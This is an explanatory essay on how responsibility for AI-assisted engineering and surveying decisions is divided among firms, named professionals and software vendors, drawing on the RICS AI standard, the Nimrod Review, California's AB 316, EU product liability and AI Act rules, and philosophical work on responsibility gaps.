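The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), the professional body for surveyors who inspect, value and manage land and buildings, regulates firms as well as people. It published its AI standard in September 2025, and the standard has applied to all its members and regulated firms since March 9, 2026 (RICS, 2026). The standard doesn't bind engineers who have no connection with RICS, but it is more specific about the firm's role than the Newfoundland guideline.

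The standard, which Pullinger and Rowlands (2025) wrote as *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, covers AI outputs that have a material impact on the service. One of its examples is a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate for a fault. A firm that uses AI in this way must:

1. assess in writing, before using the system, whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the task, taking into account the alternatives and the consequences of a wrong output;
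2. keep a register of each system, its purpose, the date of first use and the date of the next review;
3. adopt policies that set out the roles, responsibilities and liabilities of everyone who buys or uses AI, and train those people at least once a year;
4. keep a risk register, which the staff who make decisions about the firm's AI must review at least every quarter;
5. ask outside suppliers in writing about matters such as the training data and the supplier's own liability before buying, and record the risks of any missing answers.

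Before it uses such a system, the firm must also tell clients in writing when and why it will do so. The contract must explain how a client can contest the use of AI or seek redress. American engineers have had less definite guidance on disclosure, as the two answers in NSPE's Case 24-2 showed.

An "appropriately qualified and named surveyor" must still accept responsibility for using a given output. The surveyor must also prepare or supervise a written decision on whether the output is reliable enough for its purpose, including the assumptions made and any concerns. The firm is therefore accountable for choosing and managing the system, and the surveyor it names is accountable for relying on it in a particular case.

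The arrangement changes when the system produces outputs in bulk. Pullinger and Rowlands accept that nobody can sensibly write a decision about each of several thousand outputs, so firms must inspect random samples at regular intervals. Firms nevertheless "remain accountable for each output". Firm ownership matters most here, because no individual has looked at most of the outputs or could honestly claim to have judged them.

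Sampling gives the firm only limited knowledge of the outputs it is accountable for. If 2% of the outputs are wrong and a surveyor inspects 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad output is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, assuming the surveyor recognises every error in the sample. Inspecting 150 would raise the chance to about 95%. The standard doesn't set a sample size, so the firm decides how much to spend on inspection.

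RICS takes professional standards such as this one into account in disciplinary cases and expects that judges will probably do the same in legal cases. A firm that failed to write the assessment or keep the register would then have to explain its own omission, regardless of what the named surveyor had done.

### Organisations that hold the approval

In nuclear power and civil aviation, regulators give formal approval to an organisation and require it to appoint people with particular duties. Britain grants nuclear site licences only to corporate bodies. Section 7 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* places the duty to prevent harm from nuclear occurrences on the licensee. That duty stays with the licensee even when a contractor designs a new valve and software recommends its dimensions.

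A company can sensibly hold that duty only if someone inside it understands the plant. Nuclear operators therefore maintain a design authority, a part of the organisation formally responsible for knowing why the plant is designed as it is and for approving changes to it. British site licences also require the licensee to use suitably qualified people for work that may affect safety, and to appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations where appropriate. The company holds the licence, and its records show who had which authority on a given day.

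American nuclear quality rules require someone other than the original designer to verify a safety-related design, although both may work for the same organisation. A company may delegate parts of its quality programme to contractors, but it remains responsible for the whole programme. Having a second person verify the design may not be enough if both people rely on the same AI model, and the same is true of the stricter British highway checks.

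European aviation regulators approve companies as design organisations, which may then approve minor changes to an aircraft's design without sending each one to the regulator. In return, the company must have a system for controlling design work, in which engineers who did not prepare a demonstration of compliance check and sign it. The head of the design organisation declares that the product complies with the requirements. An AI tool can help write a stress analysis, but it can't hold any of these posts, and the company may lose its approval if the people in them sign without checking.

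Firm ownership fits these arrangements better than it fits an ordinary design office, because the regulator has examined the organisation as well as the engineer. They are also expensive. A nuclear operator can afford a permanent group dedicated to understanding one plant, but a 15-person consultancy that designs small warehouses can't. In a one-person practice, the firm and the approving engineer are the same, so firm ownership adds only the duty to keep better records about the tool.

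### How three organisations approved the Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air and exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. The fire most likely started when fuel overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot duct. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, on October 28, 2009. The case shows in unusual detail how responsibility for a technical judgment can spread among organisations until nobody exercises it, although no AI was involved.

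The judgment was in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The Nimrod's design flaws had lain dormant for years, and the safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, was the best chance to find them. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence group that managed the aircraft, did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

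Haddon-Cave, in the summary published as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, found failures by BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the project team. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team had a relatively junior person manage the safety case without adequate supervision. The team signed off the reports without reading them carefully and later rated the duct hazard "Tolerable".

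The process included a competent manufacturer, an outside reviewer and a customer with the final say, as a cautious organisation might ask for. Each party's signature made the others more confident in the document, but neither QinetiQ nor the project team had properly checked the analysis. Haddon-Cave wrote that the project team had "outsourced its thinking". Those involved also widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

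An engineering firm can recreate this arrangement with an AI vendor, an outside checker and a project team. The vendor supplies an analysis that looks finished, the checker assumes that the project team has tested the tool, and the team assumes that the checker will find any mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because BAE Systems knew which hazards it had left open and concealed the number, whereas a language model may leave a gap unmarked without anyone having concealed it. The firm then has even less reason to rely on the document's appearance, since there may be nobody at the vendor who knows what is missing.

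The Review also contains strong evidence that the people at the top of an organisation influence what those below them check. Its chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a target to cut the defence logistics organisation's output costs by 20% in five years. An airworthiness team had warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people, and an official note dismissed the concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry then abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and removed a tier of senior officers from the chain through which it delegated airworthiness. The project team's leader told the Review he felt "abandoned" when that tier above him disappeared.

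Haddon-Cave considered these pressures a significant causal factor in the loss. He wrote that they partly explained the personal failures in the project team, "whilst not excusing" them. A firm that halves its checking hours after buying an AI tool repeats the ministry's mistake on a smaller scale. By this reasoning, both the firm and the engineer who signs a calculation without reading it bear some responsibility.

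The Review covers only one accident, so it doesn't show how often similar arrangements work well. An investigator who knows that an aircraft has exploded can also see warnings in what looked ordinary at the time. But it is hard to dismiss concern about the unread reports as hindsight, because QinetiQ's role was to give independent advice on the work they described.

### Named duty holders

Three organisations had some responsibility for the Nimrod's safety, yet the aircraft was not well protected, which suggests that organisational responsibility is not enough. In his 2013 speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave said that the ministry's complexity had made it "difficult to divine who was responsible or accountable for what". He also criticised management by committee. His remedy was to attach the organisation's responsibility to particular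 people.

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 18 of them in principle, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The Authority, a new independent regulator, began work on April 1, 2010. Under the new system, the ministry names individual duty holders at three levels: the top of each service, the command that operates the aircraft, and the unit that flies them. Each duty holder is personally responsible for the risk to life.

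*MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, a 2012 audit by the MAA External Audit Panel, describes the duty-holder system in detail that is useful to an engineering firm. People with airworthiness duties receive a letter stating their authority, and the person who grants it also remains responsible. Duty holders appoint a chief air engineer and a senior operator to support them. Engineers in airworthiness posts can speak directly to the regulator if their commanders won't listen. Above a certain rank, these engineers must also be chartered and have relevant experience.

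The panel judged that the Ministry of Defence had completed many of the recommendations, including the appointment of duty holders. It also found that the regulator had never been fully staffed, that a burst of new regulations had created a "bow wave" of work, and that some responsibilities still needed clarifying between duty holders and the organisations that supported them. An audit of this kind can confirm that people hold the posts and understand them, but not how many accidents the posts have prevented. The ministry evidently thought the idea worth keeping, because duty holding also appears in its general health and safety policy, *JSP 815 Volume 2 Element 5* (2023).

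A design firm could adapt the scheme to AI. A named director would answer for buying the tool and for the money and time available to check its output. The head of structural engineering, say, would answer for which tasks the tool may do and how staff test it. The approving engineer would answer for the particular beam. Each would need the power to act on that responsibility. The director would need to be able to withdraw the tool, the head of structural engineering to ban it from a type of work or move a deadline, and the engineer to refuse the design. If the beam failed because the engineer had two hours for a four-hour check, the director would have to explain why the firm allowed so little time.

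This scheme also guards against a risk in the ACEC Research Institute's advice. The Institute recommends that engineering, technology, legal, personnel and risk staff govern AI together. That is reasonable because each knows something the others don't, but a group drawn from five departments can become the kind of committee that Haddon-Cave described. The Institute also recommends making an executive accountable, which prevents this if the executive can overrule the group and must explain its decisions.

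### Whether individuals can hide behind the firm

The most serious objection to firm ownership is that a company can take the blame for the people who deserve it. The company pays a settlement, its insurer covers part of the cost, and the manager who cut the hours for checking moves to a better job. The engineer who signed without reading may keep their licence. People who expect this outcome have less reason to be careful, and the public learns only that the firm made a mistake.

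The Nimrod Review is a partial answer, because it shows that an investigation into organisations can identify more individuals than a search for the person who signed. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people, as The Independent reported in *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*. Three were at BAE Systems, three were in the project team, two were at QinetiQ, and two were successive heads of defence logistics who had presided over the cuts. A licensing-style inquiry into who approved the safety case would have had little reason to examine the two heads of logistics, yet Haddon-Cave held that they bore particular responsibility for the conditions in which the others worked.

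However, it took a two-year government inquiry to produce the ten names, three years after the crash. No one will hold such an inquiry into a wrongly sized beam that causes cracks and a lawsuit. In ordinary cases, the objection is largely correct unless the firm records the names beforehand, as RICS requires for the surveyor who relies on an AI output.

One risk of naming people in advance is that firms may choose someone convenient. A company could appoint a young engineer as "AI lead", give that person no budget and no power to stop a project, and present the name to the regulator after a failure. The Nimrod project team came close to this when it put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case. An investigator can test an appointment by checking past projects to see whether the person was ever able to delay a job or withdraw a tool.

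Licensing law can also let directors and firms escape discipline. A director who isn't an engineer has no licence to lose, and where the law licenses only individuals, the licensing board may be unable to discipline the firm either. Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator can at least proceed against a firm that holds a permit. Elsewhere, the director who cut the checking time may answer only to shareholders, clients and the courts, while the engineer who worked within that time also answers to the licensing board.

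## The view that the tool's vendor must carry a share

A firm can follow every rule that RICS and PEGNL set for adopting an AI tool and still know little about it, because the vendor can decline to answer the firm's questions. People who think the vendor must share responsibility object that leaving the firm and its engineers to answer for the tool makes people responsible who lack knowledge of it.

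The vendor knows which examples the model was trained on, so it can tell whether those for a retaining wall tool included many walls in soft clay. The vendor also hears about errors from all its customers. It knows the date of each change to a hosted model, which its customers may not know.

A vendor is better placed than a firm to spot rare faults, just as a firm is better placed than a single engineer, because each sees the results of more uses. If a fault appears once in every 50,000 uses, a firm that uses the tool 2,000 times a year would encounter it about once in 25 years. A vendor with 500 such customers would have about 20 cases a year in its records, if the customers notice and report them.

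The vendor can also often fix the fault more cheaply than the tool's users can. Correcting a load factor once in the software costs far less than having engineers at 500 firms look for the error on every job. If the vendor pays nothing when the factor is wrong, it has less reason to look for the mistake, although it still has a reputation to protect.

On this view, the vendor carries only a share because it can't be the decision owner for a particular beam. It has no authority to change or refuse the design, and usually never sees it. But the vendor could be accountable for the tool, which would mean explaining how it tested the model and what faults it knew about. It could also be liable for part of the harm.

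### Licensing the people who build the tools

NSPE proposes treating these people more like engineers. In August 2021, it sent comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency that was preparing a risk framework for AI (NSPE, 2021). According to NSPE's summary, its president, Rick Guerra, asked for a licensed engineer or other certified person to take part in developing AI applications, with authority to approve or reject a project's methods. In effect, the vendor would have its own decision owner for the model.

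Two years later, NSPE (2023) adopted a position statement that covers more people. It says that those who "design, develop, or oversee" AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. It also calls for software upgrades to meet the same standard of care as the original release, so a vendor couldn't replace a thoroughly tested version with an untested one.

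NSPE has since posted an undated revision of the statement on its website. NSPE now asks for AI systems to be explainable as well as transparent, and has extended the rule on upgrades to cover hardware and infrastructure. It has also added people who "deploy" AI to the opening sentence. That could include an engineering firm's staff who install a tool for their colleagues, so the revision may return some of the burden to the customer. However, the paragraph on licensing lists people who "consult, design, develop, or oversee" and omits those who deploy, so it is unclear whether NSPE wants the firm's staff to meet the licensing standard or only the vendor's.

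Neither version explains whether every developer would need a licence or whether one engineer with enough authority would do. A specialist company such as Trueflaw could plausibly appoint someone who understands both ultrasound and the model. The proposal fits general-purpose language models less well, because their developers didn't build them to size beams and may not know that anyone uses them that way.

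NSPE can't impose any of this, since only legislatures and licensing boards can require a licence. For now, a board can discipline the engineer who relied on a faulty tool, but the people who built the tool generally have no licence to revoke.

### What California's AB 316 changes

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars defendants in civil lawsuits who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

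To win a negligence case, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. Defendants can sometimes escape liability by showing that an independent event broke the chain of causation. A vendor might have argued that its model's decision was such an event, because nobody told the model to make it.

No defendant is known to have won with this defence. The legislative analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) describes the defence as legally untested and the bill as largely preemptive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) cites one failed attempt, in which Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

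Under the law, the injured person must still prove every element of the case, and the defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (how much other people contributed to the harm). TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system. The legislature added wording to protect such evidence in September 2025, and the amended bill passed with no votes against it. Its supporters included a union of Californian engineers and scientists.

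Suppose an AI tool leaves out uplift, the upward pull of wind, when it designs a canopy. An engineer approves the design, and the canopy blows off and injures a passer-by. Neither the vendor nor the engineering firm can argue in court that the AI acted alone. The firm can present evidence that the vendor had known about the omission for months. The vendor can reply that it had instructed users to check for uplift and that the engineer didn't. If the damages were $2 million and the court put 70% of the fault on the firm and 30% on the vendor, the vendor's share would be $600,000.

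AB 316 therefore supports the vendor-share position less than it first appears to. It takes the defence away from users as well as developers. A commentary on Mondaq points out that a business using someone else's tool loses the defence even if it could see little of how the model works. The vendor can also still make its best argument, that the engineer should have caught the error, because it would be blaming a person and not the AI. The law helps the engineering firm mainly by expressly allowing it to present evidence of the vendor's fault, although the firm must still obtain that evidence.

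### Europe's rules on defective software

The European Union has gone further, at least for people who suffer physical harm. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it counts software as a product. A correction published in May 2026 settled that the directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026.

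The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) confirms in its explanatory recitals that software includes AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. The recitals also treat an AI provider as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

A claim takes several steps:

1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
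2. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.
3. If the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the vendor does disclose it but the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes it.
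5. The vendor may rebut these presumptions or prove a specific defence, such as that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge.

The recitals justify the lighter burden of proof on the ground that manufacturers know more about their products than injured people do. This is the legal version of the argument that vendors must carry a share of accountability. The injured person does not have to explain which features of an AI system make the case hard to prove.

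The directive also treats a product as within the manufacturer's control after sale, for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The vendor can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after sale if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A vendor that replaces a hosted model without telling users is therefore responsible for the replacement too.

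It covers a narrower range of losses. Suppose a defective AI tool undersizes a balcony, the engineer misses the error, and the balcony collapses under a resident. If the court finds that the defect caused the collapse, the losses would fall as follows.

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| The resident's medical costs and lost income | Yes |
| The resident's own bicycle, crushed below | Yes |
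| A laptop the resident used only for work | No, because it was exclusively professional property |
| Rent lost by the company that owns the building | No, because only people can claim |
| The engineering firm's cost of redesigning the balconies | No, for the same reason, and because it is a purely financial loss |

An engineering firm therefore can't claim for its own losses under the directive. But someone who takes over an injured person's right, by law or by contract, may bring the claim in that person's place. If the firm or its insurer compensated the resident, national law might let it pursue the vendor on this basis. Otherwise the firm must rely on its contract with the vendor or on other national law.

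The firm could also face a claim itself. A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and so does one that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service. A firm that builds its own design tool therefore has no separate vendor to hold responsible. The directive also treats design files as products if they automatically control machines such as 3D printers and lathes. Ordinary digital files are not products, so a drawing that a builder reads and interprets would fall outside this rule.

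The largest uncertainty is how the law treats the AI recommendation itself. The recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, and a vendor could argue that a recommended beam size is only information, which the engineer was free to reject. The injured person would reply that the software was the product and that it malfunctioned when it calculated the size. This reply seems stronger for a tool sold to size beams than for a general chatbot, but the courts will have to decide.

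If the injured person wins that point, the engineer's carelessness won't help the vendor much. The directive doesn't let a manufacturer reduce its liability to the victim on the ground that a third party also contributed to the damage. A warning to check every output isn't enough either, since according to the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The court would still consider who the tool was for, and a tool for qualified engineers may reasonably leave more of the checking to its users than one for the public.

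The directive will have little effect on the nuclear industry because it excludes damage from nuclear accidents that international conventions already cover. If an inspection model missed a crack in a reactor lid and this led to an accident, a separate system of liability would probably apply.

### Where design tools fall under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a regulation on the safety of AI systems, is meant to make vendors share what they know before anyone gets hurt. Its main duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with this year's amendments marked, shows how the Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally.

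Under Article 16 and the provisions it refers to, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, and have its conformity assessed before sale. The provider must also give deployers instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known limitations. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow those instructions, monitor the system, and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it.

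Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or miss what it omits, instead of judging independently. This makes the vendor partly responsible for whether the engineer's review works. A vendor that hides a tool's assumptions makes that review harder for the engineer and would itself be failing to meet Article 14.

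These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Even then, they probably won't apply to most design-office tools. The European Commission describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers a system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. A tool that helps design a lift isn't a component of the lift. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, the closest of which is as a safety component in managing and operating critical infrastructure such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or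 electricity. A program that sizes the beams of a pumping station is used to design the station, before anyone operates it.

Even under the amended definition, a separate design program is hard to describe as a safety component of a building. The definition includes components whose failure would endanger health and safety, which a faulty beam calculation clearly could, but it still requires a component "of a product or of an AI system". Whether something serves a safety function also depends on its intended purpose, which the regulation lets the provider determine, so a vendor that markets its tool as drafting assistance has a further argument that the tool falls outside the definition.

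The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) support the same conclusion. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it directly protects physical integrity, and functions that only inform or optimise do not qualify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this "a narrow gateway". The Commission gives an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of one that does qualify. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

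The Ringhals inspection model is harder to classify than a beam calculator. The plant supplies electricity, but the model only informs the analysts, which suggests that it isn't high-risk. However, the analysts rely on its screening, so a missed flaw could endanger people, which suggests that it is. Even if the model is high-risk, it may be exempt from the new duties, because they don't apply to systems already on the market or in service unless their design changes significantly. Its developers froze the model for other reasons, but doing so would also preserve that exemption.

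One duty in the postponement regulation bears directly on the knowledge argument. When a firm becomes the provider of an AI system by turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original vendor must cooperate, supply technical documents, give targeted access for testing, and inform the firm about known limitations and failure modes. But the vendor can avoid all this by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which gives general-purpose vendors an easy way to keep their knowledge to themselves.

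One duty does apply to ordinary design offices, because it covers providers and deployers of any AI system. They must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. This duty was weakened this year, and the regulation no longer requires everyone who uses AI at work to be sufficiently AI literate.

### Licences, client contracts and insurance

Neither AB 316 nor the product liability directive compensates an engineering firm for its own business losses, so the software licence often matters more to the firm. Licences commonly disclaim any promise that the output is correct and cap what the vendor will pay. The commentary on Mondaq advises businesses that use other companies' AI to review their vendors' warranties, caps and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses).

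In the canopy case, for example, suppose the firm pays the injured passer-by the full $2 million and then asks the vendor for its $600,000 share. If the licence caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, and those fees were $30,000, the firm may recover only 5% of that share. The firm is worse off if it has agreed to indemnify the vendor against claims about the firm's use of the output. The vendor can then recover the damages from the firm even if the passer-by sues the vendor directly and wins. Courts may refuse to enforce some of these clauses, but the firm can't count on that.

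The EU's product liability directive bars vendors from limiting their liability to the injured person by contract, but it leaves most arrangements between businesses alone. A vendor that loses in court can therefore recover the money from its customer under the licence. The injured person receives compensation, but the vendor has no stronger financial reason to improve the tool than it had before.

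A large firm may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap for losses caused by faults that the vendor knew about and didn't disclose, or advance notice of each model change. These terms fit the knowledge argument closely, because they make the vendor pay for what only it could have known. A 15-person consultancy that buys a subscription online will usually have to accept the standard terms or choose another tool.

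The firm's contract with its client can widen the gap between the firm's liability and the vendor's. A client might forbid the use of AI, require permission for each tool, or ask the firm to guarantee that AI-assisted drawings contain no errors. The guarantee is the most dangerous for the firm, because engineers ordinarily promise only to meet the standard of care and their professional liability insurance covers negligence. A firm that guarantees perfect drawings could owe the client for an error even without negligence, and its insurer won't pay. The vendor, meanwhile, promises nothing about the output in its licence.

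An exclusion for AI in the insurance policy would have a similar effect, but how much it excluded would depend on its wording. If a policy excluded any claim "arising from the use of AI", an insurer might refuse a claim over a wrongly sized beam because a language model had drafted some of the notes on the drawing. A narrower exclusion, covering only decisions that software made without human review, would leave most engineering work insured. Firms need to read the wording before they adopt a tool, because after a collapse it is too late to arrange other cover.

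The market has not yet settled on standard terms for dividing these risks, so two firms using the same tool for the same work may bear quite different shares of the loss from the same error. NSPE's AI Workgroup is gathering views from insurers, lawyers and engineering firms on emerging risks and gaps in current practice.

### What the vendor does not know

Vendors can reasonably reply that they don't know the site, the loads or the use. A tool may correctly size a floor for an ordinary office, which the client then fills with heavy filing cabinets. The engineer can visit the building, question the client and order a soil test, whereas the vendor sees at most what somebody typed. The engineer also chose the tool and chose to rely on its answer.

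The profession's guidance supports much of the vendor's reply. PEGNL holds the tool's users fully responsible, and Engineers Europe wants engineers to treat AI outputs as preliminary inputs that require verification. A vendor can therefore fairly ask why an unverified output reached a building site.

If a vendor charges $5,000 a year for a tool and could owe $50 million after one collapse, it will have to raise its prices, insure itself or stop selling to engineers. Some useful tools would disappear, including tools that catch errors people miss. This is a sound argument against making the vendor liable for everything, but a weaker one against making it liable for a share that reflects its own mistakes.

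The reply applies to errors that come from missing or wrong information about the project. It doesn't apply to a load factor that is wrong for every building, a fabricated code clause, or an update that made a reliable tool unreliable. If the tool would still have made the error with complete and correct information from the engineer, the vendor's ignorance of the site is irrelevant.

Both the engineer and the vendor could have prevented some errors. Suppose an engineer forgets to enter the soil type, and the tool assumes firm ground and returns a foundation design without mentioning the assumption. The engineer should have entered the soil type, but the vendor could have made the tool require it before returning a design. Engineers Europe lists sensitivity to incomplete inputs among common failures, so the vendor would struggle to argue that this mistake was unforeseeable. It seems fairer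 for the two to share the loss than for one to bear all of it.

A vendor that advertises its tool by promising that engineers will spend half as long on checking can't easily blame a customer who checks for half as long. The European directive lets a court consider how the manufacturer presented the product and how people could reasonably be expected to use it.

The knowledge argument is also limited, because it assumes that the vendor understands the faults in its tool. That is realistic for a specialist who trained a model on known cracks and tested it on hidden ones. The maker of a large general-purpose model may know the training data and the date of every change and still be unable to explain why the model moved a support in a particular frame. Making that vendor pay would compensate the injured person and encourage better testing, but it wouldn't produce anyone who could explain the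 decision.

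## The view that nobody can own a decision they do not control

People who hold the fourth position argue that putting someone's name on a decision doesn't make that person responsible for it. An engineering firm can always put a name on a drawing, even if the vendor can't explain the tool's output and the engineer had no time to check it. But if a firm wrote its receptionist's name on a bridge calculation, nobody would think the receptionist was responsible for the bridge. On this view, an engineer who lacks the knowledge, time or authority to change a recommendation is in much the same situation.

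Moral responsibility usually depends on whether a person's actions caused or contributed to the outcome and whether the person understood the situation well enough. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) calls these the causal and epistemic conditions. The political theorist Dennis Thompson adds in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that compulsion, like ignorance, can excuse a person.

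### Ten minutes to approve an analysis

Suppose an AI tool analyses a warehouse's steel frame with 300 members, and an engineer has ten minutes, or two seconds per member, to approve the result before the contractor orders the steel. The tool has treated the column bases as rigidly fixed, but the foundations will let them rotate, so the roof beams will bend more than the analysis shows.

The engineer meets the causal condition, because the contractor wouldn't have ordered the steel without the approval. Thompson rejects the excuse that a colleague would have signed instead, because everyone in the office could say the same, which would leave nobody responsible.

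Knowledge is harder to judge. In ten minutes the engineer could compare the total load with a rough hand estimate, but that wouldn't reveal the mistake about the bases. The engineer therefore didn't know the analysis was wrong, but did know that ten minutes was too short to find out. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and knowingly signing an unchecked analysis looks negligent.

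The engineer might also say that the manager left them no choice. According to Thompson, officials who say this usually mean that they didn't choose their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The engineer could still have refused to sign or asked for another day. If they would have lost their job for doing either, they deserve less blame, but they still made a choice.

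Thompson recommends describing precisely what each person is responsible for. In this case, the engineer is responsible for releasing an unchecked analysis, and the manager for allowing only ten minutes. Neither chose the fixed bases, so it would be misleading to blame either as if they had made that mistake.

### Too many hands

Thompson had named the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. People usually respond by holding either the person at the top or the whole group responsible. Thompson thought both answers distort responsibility, and that it is better to ask what each person caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

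The warehouse collapse is also a case of many hands. The vendor made fixed bases the default, a trainee left the setting alone, a manager cut the checking time, and an engineer signed. Each contribution was small, and the roof would have been safe if any one of them had acted differently. By 2017 Thompson had conceded that even after investigators have blamed everyone as far as is fair, the harm may still exceed the sum of the individual faults. A firm that blames the whole collapse on the engineer who signed is assigning that engineer more fault than anyone had.

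Thompson still thinks someone should answer. He wants organisations to appoint overseers in advance, who would be accountable for monitoring how the work is organised and for correcting its defects or recommending changes. These overseers need independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because people learn most about an organisation by working closely with its members. In the warehouse firm, an overseer would have to explain why nobody had reviewed the tool's default settings. Thompson admits that his solution adds more people, but their duties are more precise.

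He also criticises the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks for deciding not to judge individuals. In his view, an account that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision makers. A firm's report that attributed a collapsed roof only to "the process" would have the same flaw.

### Machines that nobody can predict

Thompson's problem arises with or without computers. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines create a new one. He starts from the operating manual, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for what the machine does as long as it behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

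A machine that keeps learning after its sale disrupts this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting is expensive. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings during use, and nobody in the building chose the behaviour. Matthias concludes that no one had enough control to be justly held responsible. Society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face what he calls the responsibility gap.

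Many engineering tools don't fit this argument well. The inspection model at Ringhals is frozen, so it can't learn new behaviour in the plant. A hosted language model may change, but usually because its vendor has changed it. Matthias's other concern is that nobody can read what a neural network has learned and people can only test its behaviour. This applies to both models.

Matthias also sets aside the case most relevant to engineers, in which a human expert verifies every result and takes responsibility for it. In a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, he calls this a trivial solution and rejects it because the machine is meant for places that have no expert. An engineering firm does have experts, and it usually buys an AI tool to save some of their time.

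The machine's unpredictability doesn't excuse someone who leaves the engineer too little time to check its work. Matthias says that human supervision is sometimes impossible "for economic reasons", and a ten-minute review of 300 members might seem to be such a case, which would bring back the responsibility gap. But somebody decided to save that time, and could have foreseen that the engineer would miss things.

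Matthias may also demand too much predictability. He argues that statistical knowledge of a machine's performance doesn't settle who is responsible, because it can't guarantee what a single lift will do. Yet engineers regularly take responsibility on statistical grounds. They can't predict the exact strength of each batch of concrete, so they test samples and design with a margin. They could treat an AI tool similarly if they knew its error rate. Its errors may be much harder to bound, though, because a language model can leave out a load altogether, whereas a weak batch of concrete is usually only a little weaker than expected.

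### The person who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) is more concerned that the wrong person will be held responsible than that nobody will. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

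One of her examples is the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank and wrongly concluded that there was too much water. They shut off the pumps that would have helped, and newspapers blamed human error. The operators had caused part of the accident, but they lacked the information they needed because of how the control room was designed.

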